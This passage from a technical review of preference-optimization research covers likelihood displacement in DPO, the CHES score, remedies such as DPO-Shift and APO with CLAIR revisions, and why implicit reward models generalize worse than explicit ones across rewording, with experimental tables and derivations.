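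Razin and colleagues tested the score in the same way as edit distance, by training on separate sets of pairs grouped by score. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers, and AlpacaFarm, which has human preferences. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring sets and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted these drops in probability. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

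These tests used the version without length normalization, and in the high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often the longer one. The difference in length alone might therefore predict displacement fairly well, so it would be a useful third comparison.

### What "minimal" means to the model

"I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but this isn't something I'll assist with" share almost no words, but a model may represent them in nearly the same way because both are refusals. A pair with a large edit distance can therefore be close to minimal in the model's representations.

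Edit distance also doesn't depend on where the responses differ. If two responses differ only in their last token, every hidden embedding up to that point is the same, so $S_w = S_l$ and the CHES score is exactly zero. If they differ in the first token, every later embedding can change. Moving a one-word edit from the end of a sentence to the beginning therefore leaves the edit distance at one but may change the CHES score considerably.

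CHES gives every pair of single words a score of zero, so it can't distinguish "No" over "Never" from "Yes" over "No", though training on the first moved probability to words with the opposite meaning and training on the second didn't. Only the unembeddings differ between such pairs, and the score leaves them out.

CHES also simplifies the theory in a way that matters for near-identical pairs. In the full formula, each inner product between hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, so they set all of them to one. But the coefficient is usually negative at the word that differs. For example, it is −0.42 if the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, "negative" 0.3 and a third word 0.2. The one position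 that carries the intended distinction therefore helps prevent displacement, but the CHES score treats it as contributing to displacement. The approximation worked for ordinary pairs with hundreds of tokens, but nobody has shown that it ranks minimal contrast pairs equally well.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried a more realistic task, teaching models to refuse unsafe requests. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the time, and used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses, and another model judged whether each was a refusal. A refusal always ranked above a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

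For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on this data lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No training pair rewarded helpfulness, and whenever a pair had one refusal and one compliant response, the refusal was the preferred response.

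Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of with the reward model. Random labels contain no consistent preference for softer answers, so a reward model bias toward accommodating answers can't be the main cause of the shift toward compliance. Such a bias would have favored the softer of two refusals, and training would have moved the model toward compliance, much as moving away from "Never" led toward "Yes".

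Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two compliant responses both tended to have high length-normalized CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on either kind of pair alone, the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rate fell. The lower refusal rate is puzzling for pairs with two compliant responses, which should have produced more refusals if probability always moved to the opposite kind of answer. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to predict which longer responses will gain probability.

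The pairs with two refusals are almost the reverse of minimal contrast pairs. Their wording differs freely, but both responses refuse, so the pairs contain no example of the intended distinction between refusal and compliance. The experiment shows that training on such pairs can damage a behavior that the pairs could not teach. It doesn't show that training on a refusal and a compliant response that differ by a small edit would cause the same damage.

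### Filtering, a supervised term, and better pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The 5% with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores | Refusal rates rose, and by more than with a supervised term |
| Supervised term | All of the original pairs, with a likelihood term for the chosen response | Refusal rates did not fall |
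| "Gold" data | One refusal and one compliant response per prompt, written by various models and labeled by people | Chosen responses gained probability, and refusal rates did not fall |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. With more than that, refusal rates fell again.

The comparison is uneven because the original training set had about 370 pairs and the filtered one had about 18. With one pass in batches of 32, the full set gives about 12 updates and the filtered set gives one. Less training would limit the damage, but it wouldn't explain why refusals became more common than before training. Training on a random 5% of pairs would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training. Training on the gold data also used a learning rate five times lower, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which each dataset trained stably.

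The judge in this experiment had already labeled every response, so a simpler filter would have been to drop the pairs whose labels matched. CHES is more useful when no such labels exist, for instance with general instructions, where it is unclear which property a pair is about. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves training on that kind of data.

Such a filter, applied mechanically, would also remove minimal contrast pairs. They look harmful because their scores are near zero, close to the score of a response compared with itself. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs or those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum that orders training by the difficulty of the pairs. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPOP and DPO with a likelihood term. This is evidence that difficult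 pairs can be useful in ordinary data, but the comparison measured general performance, not what each pair taught.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps pairs whose responses the model barely distinguishes. It treats each pair as a weak local signal about the underlying objective instead of widening the pair's margin directly. This reasoning fits near-identical pairs well, because a label can be informative about which response is better even if pushing the two apart is a bad way to use it.

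### Pushing less hard on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, looked at UltraFeedback and found pairs that were nearly or completely identical. One prompt had "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" as the chosen response and "Dan got coke out of the cooler" as the rejected one. For another, both responses were "Female." Their method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below one:

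$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l\big)$$

With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the direction of each step becomes

$$g_w - f g_l = f\,(g_w - g_l) + (1-f)\,g_w$$

The DPO-Shift update is a slightly weaker DPO step plus a small push toward the chosen response. For the pair in which both responses are "Female.", DPO does nothing because the gradients cancel, but DPO-Shift makes the answer more likely, as ordinary imitation would. Unlike a likelihood term with a fixed weight, this push shrinks along with the DPO step as the margin grows, so it can't outweigh that step late in training.

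The drawback is a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Compared with DPO, one step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ and the gap by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2)$. For Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the first amount was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. So a step usually leaves the chosen log-probability higher than DPO would, but widens the gap less. As $f$ fell toward 0.5, the trained models ranked fewer test pairs correctly.

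Yang and colleagues also tried $f = 1.05$, which pushes the rejected response down harder than it pushes the chosen one up. The model soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests that this happened because the second part of the step then pushes the model away from the chosen response, including everything it shares with the rejected one.

The effect on displacement was large. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is per token, and these values correspond to average log-probabilities of −1.50 and −2.94. The effect on answer quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4o scored, the results included:

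| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried, seven scored higher than DPO with Llama and three did with Qwen. The best of 16 settings will usually show some improvement by chance. At $f = 0.95$, where DPO-Shift had prevented a lot of displacement, neither model scored higher than with DPO. In a separate comparison, a judge preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to one. But the judge took into account how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors a method designed to keep such answers likely.

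Other recent remedies change different parts of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives the loss from a penalty that measures drift from the reference model differently. *ACPO* (2026) applies asymmetric constraints to models that take both images and text. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward's lack of normalization, which keeps training from properly accounting for responses outside the dataset. According to its analysis, displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens, and the term it adds corrects mainly low-probability tokens. If that holds for near-identical pairs too, a few tokens could greatly lower a chosen response's total log-probability while the rest stayed about as likely as before.

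### When displacement is harmless

DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, even though chosen responses often lose probability. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in such settings, and the MT-Bench scores for DPO-Shift also suggest this.

A simple calculation shows how this is possible. In the GPT-2 Medium runs on HH-RLHF, the chosen responses had an average log-probability of about −247 early in training, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-107}$. The model had practically no chance of writing a response that improbable, so reducing its probability to zero would free a negligible amount for other responses. But if "No" has a probability of 0.85, reducing that to zero changes most of the model's answers.

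For long responses, it therefore makes more sense to track the total probability of a kind of answer, such as refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have stopped giving any of the refusals in its training data without harm if it had given other refusals instead. Razin and colleagues found the harm only because they sampled new responses and counted the refusals.

How much harm displacement does depends on how many acceptable answers a task has. A request for travel advice has countless good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily go to another. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers saw DPO lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The Danube question falls in between, because many sentences can name the one correct sea. A drop in the probability of "The Danube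 flows into the Black Sea." does no harm as long as the model's other answers also contain "Black".

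## Statements of agreement, reworded

A model trained to prefer one sentence about the Danube may or may not prefer other sentences that give the same answer. Razin and colleagues tested the effect of rewording directly when they compared explicit and implicit reward models. They wrote a few short answers by hand, trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement to disagreement, and then changed the wording.

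The prompts were 120 statements from Persona, the dataset behind the "No" and "Never" experiment. Razin and colleagues used 80 for training and held out 40. Each prompt got one of four agreeing answers as the chosen response and one of four disagreeing answers as the rejected one, both picked at random. The answers combined these openings and endings:

| | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, original | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is" | yes, sure |
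| Rejected, original | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:" | no, never |
| Chosen, reworded | "My response would be" | certainly, absolutely |
| Rejected, reworded | "I lean toward" | not really, nope |

They started from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Llama-3.2-1B with and without instruction tuning. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, using the same original pairs and the same loss, and repeated this with three random seeds.

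The explicit and implicit models both ranked every original pair correctly, even on held-out prompts. On the reworded pairs, the explicit models still made no mistakes. The implicit models ranked 2.2% of these pairs correctly on training prompts and 1.9% on held-out ones. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

### What an accuracy of 2% means

Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so every pair is a tie. A tie counts as half a success, so a model that had learned nothing about the new wordings would score 50%. Training must therefore have lowered the score from 50% to 2%. In about 98% of cases, it raised the log-probability of the wrong answer, such as "I lean toward nope", relative to the right one, such as "My response would be certainly".

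This result concerns changes in probability. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it is reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy, so the model may still give the agreeing answer the higher probability. The result also doesn't show that the model would disagree with a statement if asked. After this training, it might well answer "A truthful reply is yes", since that is one of the responses it learned to prefer.

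The explicit models' perfect score shows that their learned preference for agreement survived rewording, but the experiment doesn't test whether they could tell when agreement was appropriate. Agreement was the chosen response for every prompt, so a model could fit the data without reading the statement. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment pairs, by contrast, the right label depended on the tweet.

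### How each kind of model updates

The difference between the two models is easiest to see if training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit model, the last layer is the vector $u$ in $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. The gradient of the reward with respect to $u$ is just $h_{x,y}$, so one step on a pair adds $\eta c\,(h_w - h_l)$ to $u$. Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ represent the complete chosen and rejected responses, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The reward of any other response, with representation $\bar h$, changes by

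$$\Delta r = \eta c\,\langle \bar h,\; h_w - h_l\rangle$$

So if the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", a step that rewards "yes" rewards "certainly" as well.

For the implicit model, the last layer contains an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. Take a token $a$ in some new response, where the hidden embedding is $h$ and the next-token probabilities are $p$. Take a token $b$ in a training response, with hidden embedding $h'$ and probabilities $q$. The gradients of their log-probabilities have the inner product $\rho\,\langle h, h'\rangle$, where

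$$\rho = \langle e_a - p,\; e_b - q\rangle = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_b - q_a + \langle p, q\rangle$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all pairs of tokens gives the change in the new response's reward:

$$\Delta r \approx \eta c \beta^2 \Big(\sum_{\text{chosen}} \rho\,\langle h, h'\rangle - \sum_{\text{rejected}} \rho\,\langle h, h'\rangle\Big)$$

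The first sum pairs the new response's tokens with those of the chosen response, and the second pairs them with those of the rejected one. The coefficient $\rho$, which the CHES score replaces with one, depends on whether the paired tokens match. It can be negative only if they differ, and is more likely to be if each token is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. When $\rho$ is negative, a chosen response can lower the reward of a new response with a similar meaning.

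Suppose the training pair is the single word "yes" over "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. All four words have the same context, so the inner products of hidden embeddings are equal and only $\rho$ matters:

| Word | $\rho$ with "yes" | $\rho$ with "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
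| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

"Certainly" loses as much as "nope", although it means the same as the chosen word, "yes". An explicit reward model could easily separate them. If it represents "yes" as (1, 0.2), "no" as (−1, 0.2), "certainly" as (0.9, 0.3) and "nope" as (−0.8, 0.1), training on the same pair raises the reward of "certainly" by $1.8\eta c$ and lowers that of "nope" by $1.6\eta c$.

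### Words that never occur in training

The tie between "certainly" and "nope" doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem about it under these assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed, and training changes only the last layer.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Each kind of model is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The test responses are also single tokens, and none of them occurs as a response in training.

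With a small enough learning rate, both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every step, however good its hidden representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the shortest vector that scores each chosen training response at least one unit above the rejected one.

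In the proof for the implicit model, a training pair moves only the unembeddings of its own two words, so the unembeddings of "certainly" and "nope" never change. Their probabilities can still change, because all the probabilities must add up to one, but both log-probabilities shift by the same amount, so the difference between the two words' rewards stays the same.

According to the theorem, the explicit reward model's success depends on the language model's existing representations. Razin and colleagues computed $u^*$ for the agreement experiment from the models as they were before reward training. It ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others. The explicit reward model therefore only had to learn to use a distinction already present in the representations.

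The same reasoning covers some minimal contrast pairs. Suppose the chosen response is "In my view, the answer is yes" and the rejected one ends in "no". The shared prefix cancels, so with fixed representations the step again moves only the unembeddings of "yes" and "no". If the test pair is "My response would be certainly" over "My response would be nope", and each ending is a single token, the two test responses tie exactly. Under these assumptions, the training pair teaches an implicit model nothing about synonyms, even though a reader would see that the pair is about agreement.

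### Why the ranking reversed

The theorem predicts 50%, but the experiment gave 2%. Razin and colleagues attribute the reversal to negative coefficients, which cancel for single words but need not cancel in longer responses. The responses' hidden representations also changed during training. In the experiment with "No" and "Never", such changes could make words with the opposite meaning more likely.

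The choice of openings probably contributed. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded agreeing answers. No training answer begins with "I", the first word of both reworded disagreeing answers. Training makes "My" less likely as a first word, which lowers the probability of the agreeing paraphrases for a reason unrelated to agreement. This is still a token-level artifact, but it comes from the opening and may reveal little about how the model treats "certainly" and "nope".

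Swapping the openings would separate the two effects. If the implicit models then ranked "I lean toward absolutely" above "My response would be nope", the opening would explain the reversal. The explicit models ranked the paraphrases correctly with the same openings, so the two kinds of model differ regardless of the result.

The overlap is possible because these are not minimal contrast pairs. "A truthful reply is sure" and "My judgement: never" have no words in common, so a model can tell them apart by any part of the sentence. If both answers had the same opening, the model would have to use the last word, and the analysis with fixed representations predicts a tie on new words instead of a reversal. The experiment also used only eight training answers and four reworded ones, and testing on many prompts doesn't make up for so few wordings.

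### Longer answers

Razin and colleagues also trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 reworded UltraFeedback's test answers by paraphrasing them with as little overlap as possible or translating them into French or Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and accepted 39. The one they rejected answered a question with only one correct response, such as the name of a country, where rewording easily changes the answer.

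Both kinds of model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on test pairs, in percent. The last two rows come from RewardBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues modified.

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
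| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model beat the implicit one in all 18 comparisons (six language models with three seeds each), on both the original test answers and paraphrases of them. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the two kinds of model by about the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues point out that ordinary test answers already use different words from the training answers, so they expect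 the implicit model to do worse there too. That is plausible, but it means the UltraFeedback results are evidence of a general gap between the models, not of a particular weakness with paraphrases. The implicit models also stayed above 50% on the paraphrases, so the reversal in the agreement experiment doesn't usually happen with longer answers.

The largest gap is on RewardBench's mathematics items, where explicit models trained on RewardMATH scored 98.8% and implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues count the move to these items as a change of wording within one subject, but Wu and colleagues found that the items' chosen and rejected answers also differ in format. The explicit models may have responded to the format, and they scored higher here than on held-out items from their own dataset.

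When tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, implicit models often did as well as explicit models or better. After training on UltraFeedback, they led by 22.4 points on RewardBench's mathematics items and by 7.6 on its code items, and tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, they led by 13.6 points on code, while both kinds of model were close to or below chance on the UltraFeedback answers. Razin and colleagues don't establish the cause. The format problem affects the mathematics items again, but it doesn't explain the advantage on code.

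### The earlier finding

The gap between explicit and implicit reward models was already known. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on the other two and on three more. On test pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it did better in over 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

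The results on familiar data differ from those of Razin and colleagues, whose explicit models led by more than ten points on UltraFeedback's own test pairs. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues. If implicit models learn about particular words, more training answers should help them by covering more of the words in the test answers. Lin and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each kind of model.

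Lin and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. In one test, they trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had different models write the answers. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both tests. The first result seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that a change of subject doesn't favor explicit models. Lin and colleagues also found exceptions where the implicit model did better. After training on Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by people, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning items and the explicit version 62.0%.

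The choice of reward model also affected the quality of a language model's answers. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write new answers, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained it on those. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model picked the answers and to 11.1% when the implicit one did. This is evidence that worse ranking leads to worse training data, but it comes from one small model.

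### Other explanations for the gap

In the route-finding experiment, the implicit reward model that couldn't write a correct route ranked test pairs slightly better than the explicit model did. This contradicts an older explanation that implicit models have the harder task. According to that explanation, an implicit model would have to learn to write correct answers in order to reward them, because it is also a language model, whereas an explicit model only has to recognize them.

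Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 2\beta$, that factor is about 7.4. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a billion, the model can therefore rank all of them above the incorrect ones and still almost never generate a correct answer.

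They also tested two other differences between the models. The gap remained when they gave the explicit model the average of all the response's token representations instead of only the final token's, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit one. They caution that representations from the middle of a response could still cause errors in an implicit model when the last token reverses the meaning, as happens in some minimal contrast pairs.

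In a third kind of reward model, the language model is given a prompt and response, along with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. This model produces its score through the same output layer as an implicit model, but it ranked the reworded statements of agreement perfectly. The difference seems to depend on whether the model takes the response as input or has to predict its tokens. This model also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate this factor.

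### Work from 2026

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer an explanation based on size. An explicit model adds one number per entry of the hidden representation, while an implicit model has an output layer with a separate vector for each token. With 2,000 entries and 50,000 tokens, the explicit model adds 2,000 numbers and the implicit model's output layer has 100 million. When they trained both kinds on randomly flipped labels, the implicit model memorized all of them and the explicit one stayed at chance. Random labels have no pattern, so a model can fit them only by using details of individual responses. Particular words are an obvious source of such details, so this result is compatible with Razin and colleagues' account.

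Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on HH-RLHF, which they relabeled with a larger reward model so that they knew the true preference probabilities. The explicit models estimated these probabilities more accurately and were better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an explicit model scored 68.0% and an implicit one scored 55.4%. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B but had different training data, so the gap may not come from the way they compute rewards.

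*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that have to find the mistake in a mathematical solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, a DPO-trained implicit model was nearly as good as an explicit one at choosing among complete solutions in the format it had trained on (26.3% and 27.1% correct). At locating mistakes in solutions with a different format, it scored 27.8 out of 100, compared with 38.2 for the explicit model. With Llama-3.2-1B there was no such gap. Neither Gao, Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrases, so the agreement experiment has not yet been replicated with more varied wording.

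Gao and colleagues argue that the problem is DPO's training objective, not the log-ratio itself. The objective constrains only the log-ratio's sum over a whole response, so the reward can end up on tokens unrelated to correctness. They kept the log-ratio but trained the model at every token to predict whether the solution would be correct. This raised the score for locating mistakes from 27.8 to 39.1, slightly above the explicit model's.

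The paper doesn't apply this method to near-identical pairs, but the method's loss is useful for them when the correct and incorrect solutions have the same length and begin with the same words. Each shared prefix then gets both labels, and the two loss terms balance where the log-ratio is zero, meaning the prefix is as likely as under the reference model. DPO has no term that keeps a shared prefix at its reference probability.

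## Answers revised by a stronger model

The near-identical preference pairs so far have been short sentences, either generated from templates or written by hand. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made pairs from full-length answers to ordinary prompts. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the model they want to improve writes an answer and a stronger model lightly revises it. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

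The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo. The reviser was prompted to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and who copies everything that needs no correction. A revision can therefore change any combination of these three properties.

In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the two to three, which was the only change needed to teach accurate counting, but it also dropped a closing question to the user and added a remark about the city's fame for food.

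### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After filtering, each had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. In the table, "on-policy" means the target model wrote both responses.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
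| On-policy judged | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judged | Better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

The Stronger Preferred control tests whether revisions make good training data simply because GPT-4 Turbo writes better responses than Llama. GPT-4 Turbo also writes every chosen response in this control, but it writes them from scratch instead of editing Llama's answers, so the two responses in a pair can differ in any way.

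By these measures, the two answers in a CLAIR pair are only slightly more similar than two answers that Llama wrote independently. CLAIR's pairs are also far from minimal compared with the Danube pair, which has a Jaccard similarity of 78% and an edit distance of five characters.

### Choosing which way the probabilities move

DPO constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so both can become less likely. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, whether that is bad depends on how the chosen responses compare with what the model already writes. Suppose the chosen response is worth 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, but the model's usual answers are worth 9. The label is right, yet making the chosen response more likely would make the model worse. About 80% of the chosen responses in the off-policy dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

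They therefore designed losses that also specify a direction, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero favors a rise in the chosen response and a fall in the rejected one. APO-down favors a fall in both, with the rejected response falling further. Three outcomes with the same margin show the difference:

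| Outcome | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both fall | −2 | −4 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.76 |
| Both rise | 4 | 2 | 0.13 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with strength $\delta(r_w)$ and the rejected one down with strength $\delta(r_l)$, where $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0$. At the start both strengths are 0.25, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step and can lower the chosen response's probability for the same reasons. The losses diverge later because DPO always keeps the two pushes equal and APO-zero does not. If $r_l$ has fallen to −3 while $r_w$ is still 0, APO-zero's downward push has shrunk to 0.045, and its upward push is 5.5 times as strong.

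APO-down's first step pushes only on the rejected response. When the two responses have similar gradients, this drags the chosen one down too.

### Results by loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Llama scored 41.45% and 40.5% on them before this training. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 checkpoints and for their average. "Imitation" means ordinary training on the chosen responses alone.

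| Dataset | Loss | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| CLAIR | Imitation | +0.95 | −1.63 | +2.70 | +0.92 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| CLAIR | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |
| On-policy judged | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| On-policy judged | Imitation | +0.65 | −0.91 | +4.20 | +2.55 |
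| On-policy judged | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| On-policy judged | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Stronger Preferred | Imitation | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | +1.65 | +0.16 |

CLAIR with APO-zero had the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The advantage of revised pairs depends on the loss, though. With plain DPO, the same pairs did worse than the on-policy pairs on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones.

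D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to whether the chosen responses are better or worse than the model's own. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are better than what Llama usually writes, so Llama should move toward them. On held-out pairs, DPO's implicit rewards were high at first, as with APO-zero, and then dropped, as with APO-down. The chosen responses in the off-policy pairs were mostly worse than Llama's own answers, and training on those pairs worked best with APO-down, as the theory predicts.

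Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a result that helps explain the early rise. If the chosen responses are fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately equivalent to imitating the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. This is because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. CLAIR's rejected responses are samples from Llama before training, so the result applies at the start of training. Later, those responses are no longer typical of the model, and lowering their probability can have side effects.

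After training, the model still assigned higher probability to the rejected answers than to the revisions in CLAIR's held-out pairs, although its implicit reward favored the revisions. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the model had good reward accuracy but poor ranking accuracy.

The size of CLAIR's lead is uncertain. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints on the test questions favors those that scored well by chance, and with the 988 questions of the June version, one score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On average scores, CLAIR with its best loss beat the on-policy pairs with theirs by 1.3 points on both versions. On AlpacaEval with a correction for length, on-policy pairs with APO-down raised the win rate more than CLAIR with APO-zero did (7.6 points versus 5.1).

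### Overlap or authorship

The control gives the strongest evidence that the contrast matters. Training Llama to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers improved it on average, and by more than training it to imitate the revisions did. The damage evidently came from contrasting the fresh answers with Llama's own, not from the fresh answers being bad examples.

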